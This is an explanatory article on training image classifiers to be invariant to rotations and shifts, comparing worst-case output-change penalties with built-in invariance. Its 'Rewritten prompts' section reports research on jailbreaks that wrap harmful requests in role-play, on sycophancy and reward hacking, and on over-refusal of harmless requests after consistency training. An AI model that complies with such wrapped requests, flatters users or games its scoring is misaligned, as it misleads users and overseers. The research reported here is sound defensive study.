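# Penalising the Largest Change Under Label-Preserving Transformations, Compared With Building Invariance Into the Model

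## What the penalty on the largest change is, and what a hard constraint is

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for it, such as "dog" or "ship". Most classifiers today are neural networks, functions with many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the network makes few errors on labelled examples. Many changes to a photograph, such as those caused by tilting the camera, should not change its label, but ordinary training does not guarantee that the network's output stays the same. One remedy is to add a penalty during training that grows with the largest change in the output over a range of tilts. Another is to design the network so that these tilts cannot change its output, whatever the weights.

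A classifier that labels an upright photograph correctly may misclassify it when it is rotated. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) shows an image that a standard network classifies correctly at most of the angles tried but calls an airplane at one of them. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) reports tests with rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the network had a natural accuracy (accuracy on untransformed test images) of 93%. Its worst-case accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under every transformation tried, was 3%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, natural accuracy was 76% and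 worst-case accuracy was 31%. Random rotations and shifts reduced accuracy much less than the worst ones, which is the reason for penalising the largest change and not just a typical one.

Newer models still seem to have the problem, though the evidence is less direct. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, compared the internal features that four widely used image encoders compute for a written character and for its rotated copy. The features stayed similar up to about 30 degrees and became less similar beyond that. The researchers also asked models that handle both images and text whether one picture was a rotated version of another. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the true pairs when the pictures were photographs rotated by quarter turns, but only 53% when they were printed letters rotated by 10 to 90 degrees. Matching pairs is a different task from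 naming an object, so these figures do not measure classification accuracy.

This matters most under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. For example, a network trained on upright photographs may be used mostly on tilted ones.

### Transformations, orbits and invariance

A label-preserving transformation is a change to the input that should leave the correct label the same, such as turning the dog photograph by 20 degrees. The definition concerns the correct label, so the turn preserves the label even when the classifier's answer changes.

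Rotations by every angle form a group. A group is a family of transformations that contains the identity (a turn of 0 degrees), an inverse for each member (a turn of −20 degrees undoes a turn of 20) and every combination of its members (a turn of 20 degrees followed by one of 30 is a turn of 50). Rotations of at most 30 degrees do not form a group, because two turns of 20 degrees make one of 40.

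The orbit of the dog photograph contains every image the group can turn it into, which here means the same picture at every angle, including upside down. The full orbit is often too large. Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998) point out in *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* that a large enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9. We therefore need a smaller set, called the transformation set, which contains the transformed versions of one input over which the output should stay constant. For the dog, it might contain the versions within 30 degrees of upright.

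Yang and colleagues define the sets in their theory so that they never overlap, which puts the upright dog and the dog at 10 degrees in the same set. But a training program has no information about how far a given photograph already tilts, so it searches a fixed range on either side of the image's current position. If the dog already leans at 25 degrees, a range of 30 degrees reaches as far as 55.

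A model f is invariant if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the set of transformed versions of an input x. The output f(x) is the full list of scores, one for each possible label, and the classifier's answer is the label with the highest score. A model can therefore give the same answer for every x′ without being invariant. If the score for "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when the image is rotated by 20 degrees, the answer is still "dog", but the model is not invariant because its output has changed.

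Equivariance is a looser condition than invariance. An equivariant model's output changes in a known, matching way when the input is transformed. For example, if a network returns the dog's outline instead of the label "dog", turning the photograph by 20 degrees should turn the outline by 20 degrees too. In symbols, f(g·x) = ρ(g)·f(x), where g is the rotation of the input and ρ(g) is the matching action on the output. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which invariance is the special case where ρ(g) leaves the output unchanged. Equivariance matters even when the goal is only an invariant label, because many networks with built-in invariance consist of equivariant layers followed by an invariant step.

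### Three losses

Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. The ordinary loss is

E [ ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

Here X is an image drawn at random from the data, Y is its correct label and f(X) is the list of scores the model gives it. The function ℓ measures how badly the scores fit the label, and E is the average over images and labels. In practice the average runs over the training examples.

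The worst-case loss replaces each image by the version of it that the model handles worst:

E [ sup ℓ(f(x′), Y) ], with x′ ranging over G(X)

G(X) is the transformation set of X, and sup (supremum) means the largest value of ℓ over all x′ in that set. Strictly, it is the least upper bound, since there may be no x′ that attains it.

The penalised loss keeps the ordinary loss and adds a second term, the worst-case penalty:

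E [ ℓ(f(X), Y) + λ · sup h(f(X), f(x′)) ], with x′ ranging over G(X)

The function h measures the distance between two outputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the outputs are equal. The positive weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss. Replacing the supremum with the mean over random transformations gives the average penalty.

In an invented example, the set holds three pictures of the dog, rotated by 0, 10 and 20 degrees, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 respectively. Here ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, and h is the squared difference between two "dog" probabilities. The ordinary loss on the upright picture is then 0.11, and the worst-case loss is 1.20, from the picture at 20 degrees. The penalty is (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36, so with λ = 1 the penalised loss is 0.47.

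Suppose another network gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 at all three angles. Its worst-case loss is again 1.20, but its penalty is zero, because the penalty measures only inconsistency, not error. A network that returned identical scores for every picture would also have zero penalty, and only the ordinary loss keeps training from producing such a network.

### What separates the four options

Data augmentation and adversarial training use the same knowledge about transformations without a penalty on changes in output.

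| Option | What it does | What the loss compares | What follows for new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Trains on randomly transformed copies of the inputs | Output with label | No guarantee |
| Adversarial training | Trains on the transformed copy of each input with the highest loss | Output with label | No guarantee |
| Worst-case penalty | Adds the largest change in output to the loss | Output with label, and output with output | No guarantee |
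| Hard constraint | Allows only models that are invariant or equivariant by design | Output with label | Exact for every input and every member of the group |

Augmentation is closer to a penalty than it looks. Leen, in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, worked out the relation for the squared error, where the label is a number t. For one image x and one transformed copy x′,

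(t − f(x′))² = (t − f(x))² + (f(x) − f(x′))² + 2 (t − f(x)) (f(x) − f(x′))

Averaging both sides over random transformations gives the loss under augmentation on the left. The right side has the ordinary loss, an average penalty, and a term for the correlation between the model's error and its change in output. The correlation term is zero if the model is already invariant, or if it already predicts the expected label for each input. Augmentation therefore roughly amounts to applying an average penalty, and the spread of the random transformations determines its strength. With an explicit penalty, the strength can be adjusted directly through the coefficient λ.

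Adversarial training compares the model's output on a transformed image with the correct label, whereas the penalty compares that output with the model's output on the original image. The penalty therefore doesn't require labelled images.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) built a method on this point in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, using small amounts of pixel noise rather than rotations. For each input, they look for the noise, up to a fixed size, that changes the model's output most, and they penalise that change. Because the search uses no label, the method can also train on unlabelled examples. *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) applied the idea to transformations that preserve the class. Some searches do need labels, though. Yang and colleagues also tested penalties that first pick the transformed image with the highest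 loss and then compare the two outputs. That search needs the label, although the comparison does not.

A hard constraint needs no search during training. A simple way to get one is to run any network f on the photograph in all four quarter-turn positions and average the four outputs:

F(x) = ¼ [ f(x) + f(r·x) + f(r²·x) + f(r³·x) ]

where r is a turn of 90 degrees. Feed in r·x instead of x and the same four terms appear in a different order, so F does not change. This holds for every photograph and for any weights, including those of a network that has had no training at all.

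The constraint in this example has two drawbacks. A 20-degree rotation is not in the group, so the constraint does not stop the model from classifying the rotated dog as an airplane. It also forces the model to give the same output for an upright digit and an upside-down one, which is wrong for a 6. A constraint of this kind has to cover a whole group of transformations, whereas a penalty can work with any range of transformations that a program can generate.

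The contrast is usually described as *hard* versus *soft*. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses "hard" for equivariance that the architecture enforces and "soft" for equivariance that a weighted term in the loss encourages. It adds that even the textbook case of a built-in symmetry, the response of convolutional networks to shifted images, is only approximate because of pixel grids and image borders. The soft version has a deeper limit. According to *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026), a small measured error describes only the data and transformations used to measure it. A low penalty on a million training photographs therefore doesn't establish how the model will behave on a new one.

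The two approaches are still related. A hard constraint requires the largest change to be exactly zero on every input. Yang and colleagues relax this by requiring only that the change stay below a small tolerance, and then replace that requirement with a penalty of λ per unit of change.

### Where the penalty came from

The idea of penalising a network for responding to irrelevant changes dates from the early 1990s. In *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Victorri and colleagues applied it to images of handwritten digits. As a digit rotates, its pixel values trace a curve, and the tangent vector gives the curve's direction at the original image. They computed this vector by rotating the image by a tiny angle, subtracting the original pixel by pixel and dividing by the angle. Their penalty was the squared derivative of the network's output along the tangent vector, multiplied by a weight μ, which corresponds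 to λ. For invariance the target derivative is zero, so this term needs no label. In a small test, fitting a curve with three flat stretches, training settled after 1,300 passes through the data, compared with 8,000 for training on distorted copies. But the derivative describes only the response to very small changes, so an output that is flat at 0 degrees can still jump before 20 degrees.

Abu-Mostafa's *A Method for Learning from Hints* (1992) defines the error for an "invariance hint" as (g(x) − g(x′))², where g is the model and x and x′ are two separate inputs that should receive the same answer. This is the core of the modern penalty, except that it is averaged over pairs instead of taking the maximum. Abu-Mostafa preferred to build the invariance directly into the model where possible, because the model then gets the full benefit of the hint.

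The maximum over transformations has a different origin. In 2007, *Convex Learning with Invariances*, by Teo, Globerson and colleagues, defined the cost of a prediction as its cost under the worst transformation of the input, and minimised an upper bound on it. The method needs only a procedure for finding the worst transformation; the transformations need not be small or form a group. One application was a spam filter that had to withstand changes in word counts. The cost measures the prediction against the true label, so the paper is more a forerunner of the worst-case loss and adversarial training than of the penalty on changes in output.

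Yang and colleagues brought these lines of work together in 2019 under the name "invariance-inducing regularization" and tested it on small rotations and shifts. Their loss is the ordinary loss plus λR, where R can take different forms. If R is the largest distance between two outputs, the result is the worst-case penalty. If R is the worst-case loss on an image minus its ordinary loss, then at λ = 1 the ordinary loss cancels, leaving adversarial training. They also added the penalty to the worst-case loss, which trains a model on the hardest version of each image and also penalises inconsistent outputs.

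## Deciding which transformations must leave the label alone

The worst-case penalty and the worst-case loss both depend on a set of transformations chosen before training. If the set is too narrow, the model will be unreliable on inputs it receives in use. Too wide a set pushes the model to give the same answer for inputs with different correct labels, and ordinary test scores may not reveal the damage.

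### From the natural range to the search range

Yang and colleagues derive the search range for rotations and shifts from the data, so that it includes only versions of an image that actually occur. Upside-down towers, for example, are rare in photographs, and a classifier doesn't need to be robust to a rotation that would also mislead a person.

An image's position in its set is unknown, so the search has to cover the whole set from any starting point. The smallest range that does so runs from −Δ* to +Δ* around each image, where Δ* is the largest angle between any two members of the same set, taken over all sets. The range must be symmetric because crossing the widest set takes a rotation of Δ* in one direction from one edge and in the opposite direction from the other. Horizontal and vertical shifts each get their own Δ* in the same way.

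Suppose the handwritten digits in a collection lean between −15 and +15 degrees. The largest rotation between two versions of a digit is 30 degrees, so the search must cover −30 to +30.

| Digit's own tilt | Tilts that the search reaches | Searched tilts outside the natural range |
|---|---|---|
| −15° | −45° to +15° | −45° to −15° |
| 0° | −30° to +30° | −30° to −15° and +15° to +30° |
| +15° | −15° to +45° | +15° to +45° |

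Half of the searched angles lie outside the natural range, whatever the digit's starting angle. If the digits also vary in position, and the search doubles the range of both shifts, only about an eighth of the searched combinations lie inside the natural ranges. Training therefore minimises the largest loss or change over the search range, which is an upper bound on the largest over the true set. A narrower search of ±15 degrees would cover the whole natural range for an upright digit, but for a digit at −15 degrees it would stop at 0.

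The extra width does no harm as long as a digit at 45 degrees still looks like the same digit. But doubling a safe range can make it unsafe. If the 6s in a collection are rotated between −60 and +60 degrees, none of them looks like a 9. The construction then gives Δ* = 120, and a search starting from a 6 at +60 degrees reaches +180, where the 6 has become a 9.

Δ* usually has to come from prior knowledge, since the sets themselves are unknown. Yang and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly people name rotated images, and taking the range of angles over which their reaction time stays roughly constant. In their own experiments they searched 30 degrees and 3 pixels in each direction. By their construction, this fully covers only sets that are at most 30 degrees wide. (A model whose output did not change at all within 30 degrees of *any* starting angle would be invariant to every rotation,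 because the steps chain together. This matters more for built-in constraints.)

### What a label change inside the set does

In *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, King, Mixon and colleagues (2026) use the digits 6 and 9 to argue for stability under small transformations but not large ones. Their practical example is forecasting whether a tropical cyclone will intensify rapidly. A storm's motion makes it lopsided, so its orientation carries information that full rotation invariance would discard.

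The penalty and the hard constraint have different effects when the set of transformations is too wide. Suppose an image of a 6 and its upside-down copy, whose correct label is 9, are equally common. A model that is invariant to half turns must give both images the same output, so the best it can do is assign each label a probability of 0.5, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 per image.

Under a penalty the two outputs may differ. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct label of each image, and let h be the squared difference between the two probabilities of "6". The penalised loss per image is then

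−ln p + λ (2p − 1)²

For λ up to 0.25 the best p is 1, so the penalty changes nothing. At λ = 1 the best p is 0.68, and at λ = 10 it is 0.52. The answers are still correct, but the model has lost so much confidence in them that a little noise would flip them. The labels can therefore outweigh a mistaken penalty, which they cannot do with a mistaken constraint.

Data augmentation has no such adjustable weight. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun prove in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022) that if some transformed inputs have a different true label, and the model is flexible enough to fit the augmented training data perfectly, then the model must differ from the true labelling function. A perfect fit gives those inputs their old labels, which are now wrong. Collecting more data with the same augmentation doesn't remove the error.

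### A range that suits one class and harms another

The safe range also varies between classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun studied random cropping, which cuts a piece out of each training picture and enlarges it. They trained a standard network on ImageNet repeatedly, lowering the smallest permitted piece from 100% of the picture to 8% across the runs. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. They also gave cropped pictures to six networks that others had trained. Some classes were still recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others began to lose their label at around 50%.

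When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from the classes that suffer, accuracy on those classes fell just as fast as before. They also found that weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights without transforming the images, affects classes unevenly, so label changes cannot be the whole explanation.

*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) later showed that much of the apparent harm came from networks switching from one acceptable label to another. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, though several may fit. When the networks were scored again with human-checked labels that accept more than one right answer, the 50 classes that had suffered most lost about 1% in accuracy instead of 5%. For "barn spider", the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy.

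Kirichenko and colleagues found that some real harm remained because a tight crop of a car can look just like a photograph of a wheel. The network learns to answer "car" for such pictures, and accuracy on "wheel" falls. Leaving wheel pictures uncropped does not help, because the misleading crops come from car pictures. When the researchers instead adjusted the cropping for the classes that attracted wrong answers, accuracy on the affected classes rose by 2.5%. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) also reports that a method that treats the problem as a two-player game reduced class-dependent effects on five datasets.

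After transforming an image of a car, one has to check both that it still shows a car and that it does not now look like a typical member of some other class. A penalty can use a different range of transformations for each class during training, because each training image has a label. A hard constraint cannot easily do this, because choosing the range would require the class, which the model has not yet predicted.

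### Models that are too invariant

Researchers studying small changes to pixels ran into the same problem. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that networks are too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too invariant to many relevant ones. It partly blamed the standard training loss and proposed an extension that encourages a network to use all task-relevant features. A follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), found that networks trained to withstand small pixel changes were more likely than ordinary networks to ignore relevant changes.

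Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether people would still give an image the same label after limited changes to its pixels. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For each digit, a program looked for a training image of a different digit, lined it up with small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and saw a different digit from the original in 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

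One of the tested models came with a proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change within the limit could alter its answer. On the automatic examples, the model kept the original label in 96% of cases but agreed with the human labellers in only 63%. On the handmade examples, it agreed with them in 12%. The proof was correct, but the limit was loose enough to allow changes that turn one digit into another.

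Accuracy on unmodified digits did not reveal excessive invariance, since all the models in the main comparison scored 99%. The dataset contains so few in-between shapes that a model can be far too invariant and still score well on the test set. Someone who sets the range by checking only this accuracy could therefore miss the problem. A better check is to have people label examples from the far end of the range.

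Tramèr and colleagues also prove that there is no easy general way to set the range. With a distance measure that placed any two inputs with the same label closer together than any two with different labels, anyone could classify a new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Constructing such a measure is therefore as hard as the classification task itself. Rotations and shifts are less affected by this problem because people know what they do to an object, whereas a limit on pixel changes does little to ensure that the picture still shows the same thing. The MNIST results date from 2020, but a similar failure appeared in language models in 2026, as described below.

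### What a computer does when it rotates an image

Even a well-chosen rotation changes more than the angle of an image. After a turn of 20 degrees, the points of the new pixel grid fall between the old ones. Yang and colleagues fill them in by bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels and slightly blurs the image. Turning a square image by 30 degrees inside its own frame also cuts off about 15% of it at the corners and leaves an equal area of the frame empty, which Yang and colleagues fill with black.

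Rotating an image digitally adds blur and black corners that a photograph from a tilted camera would not have. Part of the change that the penalty measures may therefore come from these artefacts, and a network may learn to ignore black corners without learning much about tilt. To check whether lost content explained the errors, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each image with a black canvas before transforming it, so that nothing was cut off. Accuracy still fell, which rules out cropping as the main cause, but the images still had the blur and a black border.

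The artefacts also affect the theory. Yang and colleagues assume that each grid of pixels corresponds to exactly one continuous image, so that rotating it introduces no error. In practice, turning an image by 20 degrees and back doesn't restore the original pixels, so the rotations a computer performs do not quite form a group. Quarter turns of a square image are an exception because every pixel lands exactly on a grid point, which is one reason built-in constraints often use them.

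### Learned transformations

Replacing a hospital's microscope scanner or photographing a street at dusk instead of noon leaves the correct label alone, but unlike a rotation, neither change has a formula. King and colleagues list simpler cases that groups of rotations, shifts and stretches do not capture, such as elastic distortions and cropping, which has no inverse because it discards part of the image.

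Where examples of the variation exist, a second network can learn to produce it. Robey, Pappas and Hassani developed this approach in *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021). They use a network G(x, e) that takes an image x and a code e for the conditions, and returns the same content under those conditions. Training G requires images from several sources, such as several hospitals, but not pictures of the same tissue from two scanners. Varying e then produces a transformation set, and the requirement on the classifier takes the familiar form

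f(G(x, e)) = f(x) for every e

The penalty works as before, with e in the place of the angle.

The range must still be chosen, and that choice now depends on the data used to train G. If every training hospital used a similar scanner, G may be unable to imitate a very different one at any value of e. G can also change the label. If one hospital contributed mostly slides with tumours, G might add tumour-like cells as part of that hospital's "style", and the penalty would train the classifier to ignore them. A pathologist would have to look at the generated slides to check for this.

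A learned transformation is also hard to build into the model exactly. The average over four quarter turns is invariant only because turning the input reorders the same four images. If a similar average used G, replacing x with G(x, e) would produce images outside the original list, because two applications of G need not equal a single one, and one need not undo another. The average would therefore change. Using more samples of e might reduce the change but wouldn't eliminate it.

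### Rewritten prompts

Language models have a problem similar to that of the tilted photograph. A model may answer a question correctly but then get it wrong when the user adds "I think it's B", which is called sycophancy. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes this as a failure of f(g(x)) = f(x), where g changes the user's stated preference and f is the model's behaviour. A jailbreak violates the same equation by wrapping a harmful request in a story or role-play so that the model complies.

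Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two ways of training for this invariance. Both use pairs of prompts: a clean one and a wrapped one that adds the misleading text. In the first method, which Chua and colleagues had introduced as bias-augmented consistency training, the original model answers the clean prompt. Training then raises the probability of that answer y when the model receives the wrapped prompt x. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss as

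−Σ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to y, and the sum runs over the wrapped prompts. The other method, activation consistency training, compares the model's internal activations on the two prompts and penalises the squared difference. It does so only for the words that both prompts share at the end.

Like the worst-case penalty, both methods compare the model with itself and don't need correct labels, but their reference is the original model's behaviour, which stays fixed.

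To measure sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues added a wrong suggestion to multiple-choice exam questions and counted how often the model avoided it. For Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, the rate rose from 70% to 80% with training on answers and to 82% with training on activations. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 86% to 89% and 87% respectively. Accuracy on questions without the suggestion hardly changed for Gemma and fell by one to three points for Gemini.

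On jailbreaks, both the gain and the drawback were larger. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 68% to 3%. But on a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the share the model answered fell from 98% to 73%. The model had become less responsive to the wrapping around a request and, it seems, to some of what distinguishes a harmless request from a dangerous one.

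The wrapped prompts in these experiments were fixed before training. People designed the kinds of wrapping, and nobody searched for the wording that would change the output most. The jailbreak data came a little closer to a worst case, because the researchers kept only examples in which the model refused the clean request and complied with the wrapped one. But they made that selection once, using the original model.

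*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fixed pairs of clean and wrapped prompts, but the current model writes a new answer to the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model scores each word of that answer as a reply to the clean prompt, and training moves the current model towards those scores. Averaged over three model families, this reduced the share of questions on which the model adopted the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for training on fixed answers.

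Han and colleagues used a worst-case search only in the evaluation, where they trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attacks succeeded on about 12% and 4% of the harmful requests for two Qwen models trained on fixed answers, and on 0% and 1% for the same models trained with fresh answers.

The range problem also arises in consistency training. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested what such training does when the user's hint is correct. They compared four methods on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides the two methods above, they included one that matches attention patterns, from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), and one that rewards the model for giving the suggested answer equally often with and without the hint. On questions the models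 got wrong without a hint, training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. This is expected, because ignoring every hint minimises all four objectives.

Unlike turning a 6 into a 9, adding a hint to an exam question never changes the correct answer, so it is label-preserving in the strict sense. But a hint can be evidence about the answer. If a model is right 60% of the time on some topic and its user is right 90% of the time, a model that ignores the user's hint loses useful information. A transformation should therefore enter the set only if it preserves the label and the part of the input it changes carries no information about the label.

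The set was also too narrow because Gupta and colleagues placed every training hint before the question. When the test hint also came first, each method removed at least 80% of the tendency to follow wrong hints. When it came after the answer options, the two methods that match activations or attention removed only 14% to 28%. The models had become invariant to hints in the position used in training, much as a network trained on tilts of up to 15 degrees may still fail at 25.

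Consistency training can preserve bad behaviour as well as good. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that the training reliably reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but increased sycophancy. The increase was strongest in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and nearly absent in instruction-tuned ones. One likely reason is that the sycophantic answers varied much less to begin with, so a method that rewards agreement reinforced them. Irpan and colleagues guard against this by keeping only prompts on which the original model already behaves well.

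A program can make a language model exactly invariant to one fixed sentence by deleting that sentence from every prompt. Nobody can build in exact invariance to every misleading hint or role-play, because the program would have to reduce all versions of a request to the same clean text. To do that, it would have to decide which words matter, which is much of the language model's task.

Irpan and colleagues came close to the exact version in an experiment. While Gemma 2 2B processed a wrapped prompt, they overwrote its activations at every layer and position with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. But the method requires the clean prompt, which nobody has for an arbitrary user message.

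## Measuring how much the output changes

Once the transformation set is chosen, the penalty needs a distance h between two outputs. Different distances can make different transformations in the set the worst, and they tolerate different kinds of change.

### Logits, probabilities and KL divergence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each label, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum:

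pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 0 gives each label a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3.5 gives the label with the higher logit a probability of 0.97. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, as *FragileFlow* (2026) notes, so two images can have different logits and identical probabilities.

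The simplest measure is the squared distance, which adds up the squared differences over all labels. It works on logits or on probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two lists of probabilities P and Q:

D_KL(P, Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

KL divergence is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise, but it is not a true distance. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that its value can change when P and Q swap places, and that it violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This matters because the penalty compares the output for each rotated dog image only with the output for the original. With a true distance, if the outputs for two rotated images are each within 0.1 of the original output, they are within 0.2 of each other,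 but KL divergence doesn't guarantee this.

### Five penalties

Yang and colleagues compare five penalties built from these measures. Here f is the list of logits and ‖·‖² is the squared distance. They apply softmax to the logits before computing any KL divergence.

| Penalty | Formula for an image X with label Y | Which x′ in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss | ℓ(f(x′), Y) − ℓ(f(X), Y) | The one with the highest loss |
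| Squared distance | ‖f(X) − f(x′)‖² | The one with the largest distance |
| KL | D_KL(f(x′), f(X)) | The one with the largest divergence |
| ALP (adversarial logit pairing) | ‖f(x′) − f(X)‖² | The one with the highest loss |
| KL-C | D_KL(f(x′), f(X)) | The one with the highest loss |

For a single image, the squared distance is zero only if every member of the set has the same logits as the original, and KL is zero only if every member has the same probabilities. Yang and colleagues state that if either measure is zero everywhere, the model is invariant. The other three can be zero for an image even when its output changes. For example, if the original photograph has the highest loss in its set, no rotation raises the loss, and ALP and KL-C compare the photograph with itself.

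In the idealised theory, every version of the dog also occurs in the data as an original, with the same set of versions and the same label. If ALP or KL-C is then zero everywhere, the model must be invariant, because all versions must match the same hardest one. A zero rise in loss still does not guarantee invariance, because it fixes only the probability of the correct label, and with three or more labels, probability can still shift between the wrong ones. A real training set usually contains only one version of each dog, so this argument is of little practical help.

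### An example with two labels

Suppose a network classifies images as "dog" or "cat". It assigns "dog" a probability of 0.60 for a photograph of a dog, and 0.45, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.97 for four rotated copies. The table compares each copy with the original. Both squared distances sum the squared differences over the two labels, and the last column assumes that the two logits are equal and opposite.

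| "Dog" probability of the copy | Change in loss | KL divergence | Squared distance, probabilities | Squared distance, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | +0.288 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| 0.55 | +0.087 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 0.62 | −0.033 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.97 | −0.480 | 0.388 | 0.274 | 4.71 |

The copy at 0.45 has the highest loss and is the only one the network misclassifies. The largest change, by all three measures, is at 0.97, where the network's prediction is correct and made with high confidence.

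A penalty on the change between 0.60 and 0.97 shrinks if the 0.60 rises, which is desirable, but also if the 0.97 falls. Lowering the 0.97 to 0.60 would cut the largest squared distance between probabilities from 0.274 to 0.045 without correcting the one error, the copy at 0.45. That copy has no influence on this training step because the penalty counts only the largest change. A pure change penalty ignores the label, so it can make a correct answer less confident.

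ALP and KL-C use the label to select the copy at 0.45, then reduce the gap between 0.45 and 0.60. This can raise the score of the wrong answer or lower the score of the right one, so these penalties also rely on the ordinary loss to keep the output on the original from shifting.

The KL penalty has its origin in a method called TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They derived it for two labels and small pixel changes, with a single score f(x) whose sign is the model's answer. Their penalty was

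max φ(f(X) · f(x′) / λ)

where φ is a decreasing function and λ, unlike the λ in the rest of this text, makes the penalty weaker as it grows. The product of the two scores is lowest for the copy that has moved furthest towards the other answer, or across to it. If the score is the gap between the "dog" and "cat" logits, this formula selects the copy at 0.45, not the one at 0.97. It does so without the label, by trusting the model's answer on the original. If that answer is wrong, the formula selects the copy that is closest to being right.

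The version for many labels uses KL divergence, which loses this sense of direction. Papers also differ in the order of its two arguments. *SORA* (2026) puts the original first, whereas *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the altered image first, as Yang and colleagues do. The order hardly matters for the copy at 0.45, where the divergence is 0.045 with the original first and 0.046 with the altered image first. But putting the original first penalises a confident copy of an uncertain original much more heavily. For the copy at 0.97, it almost doubles the divergence, from 0.388 to 0.748, because the copy's "cat" probability of 0.03 is then in the denominator.

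For small changes there is a simple link between KL divergence and the logits. *FragileFlow* gives the general formula, which for two labels becomes

D_KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p) d²

where p is the probability of one label and d is the change in the gap between the logits. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 at a probability of 0.60 but only 0.03 at 0.97. KL divergence therefore tolerates shifts in the logits once the model is confident, while the squared distance on logits penalises the same shift equally at any level of confidence.

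### Squared distance or KL divergence

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, compared six ways of measuring the change. Besides squared distance and KL divergence, they tested:

- the sum of absolute differences (ℓ1);
- cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of two lists of numbers;
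- the Wasserstein-1 metric, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one collection of outputs into another;
- a small discriminator network trained to tell the outputs for original images from those for transformed ones.

The experiments used networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three families of transformations. One removed fine texture, one rotated the image by 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees, and one changed its contrast, including turning it into a negative. For rotation, training used each image upright and at 60 degrees; for contrast, it used each image and its negative. Training did not include a search for the worst case. Testing used all the transformations in each family.

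The researchers measured natural accuracy, worst-case accuracy and a new invariance score. To compute the score, they pooled all transformed copies of test images with the same label and, for each copy, found the others whose network outputs were nearest to its own. The score is the share of these neighbours that came from the same original image as the copy.

Each cell below gives worst-case accuracy and then the invariance score, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

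| Test | No penalty | ℓ1 | Squared distance | Cosine | KL | Wasserstein | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, texture | 99.0 / 99.2 | 99.0 / 100 | 99.0 / 100 | 99.1 / 99.0 | 68.7 / 76.0 | 98.4 / 60.7 | 98.8 / 35.0 |
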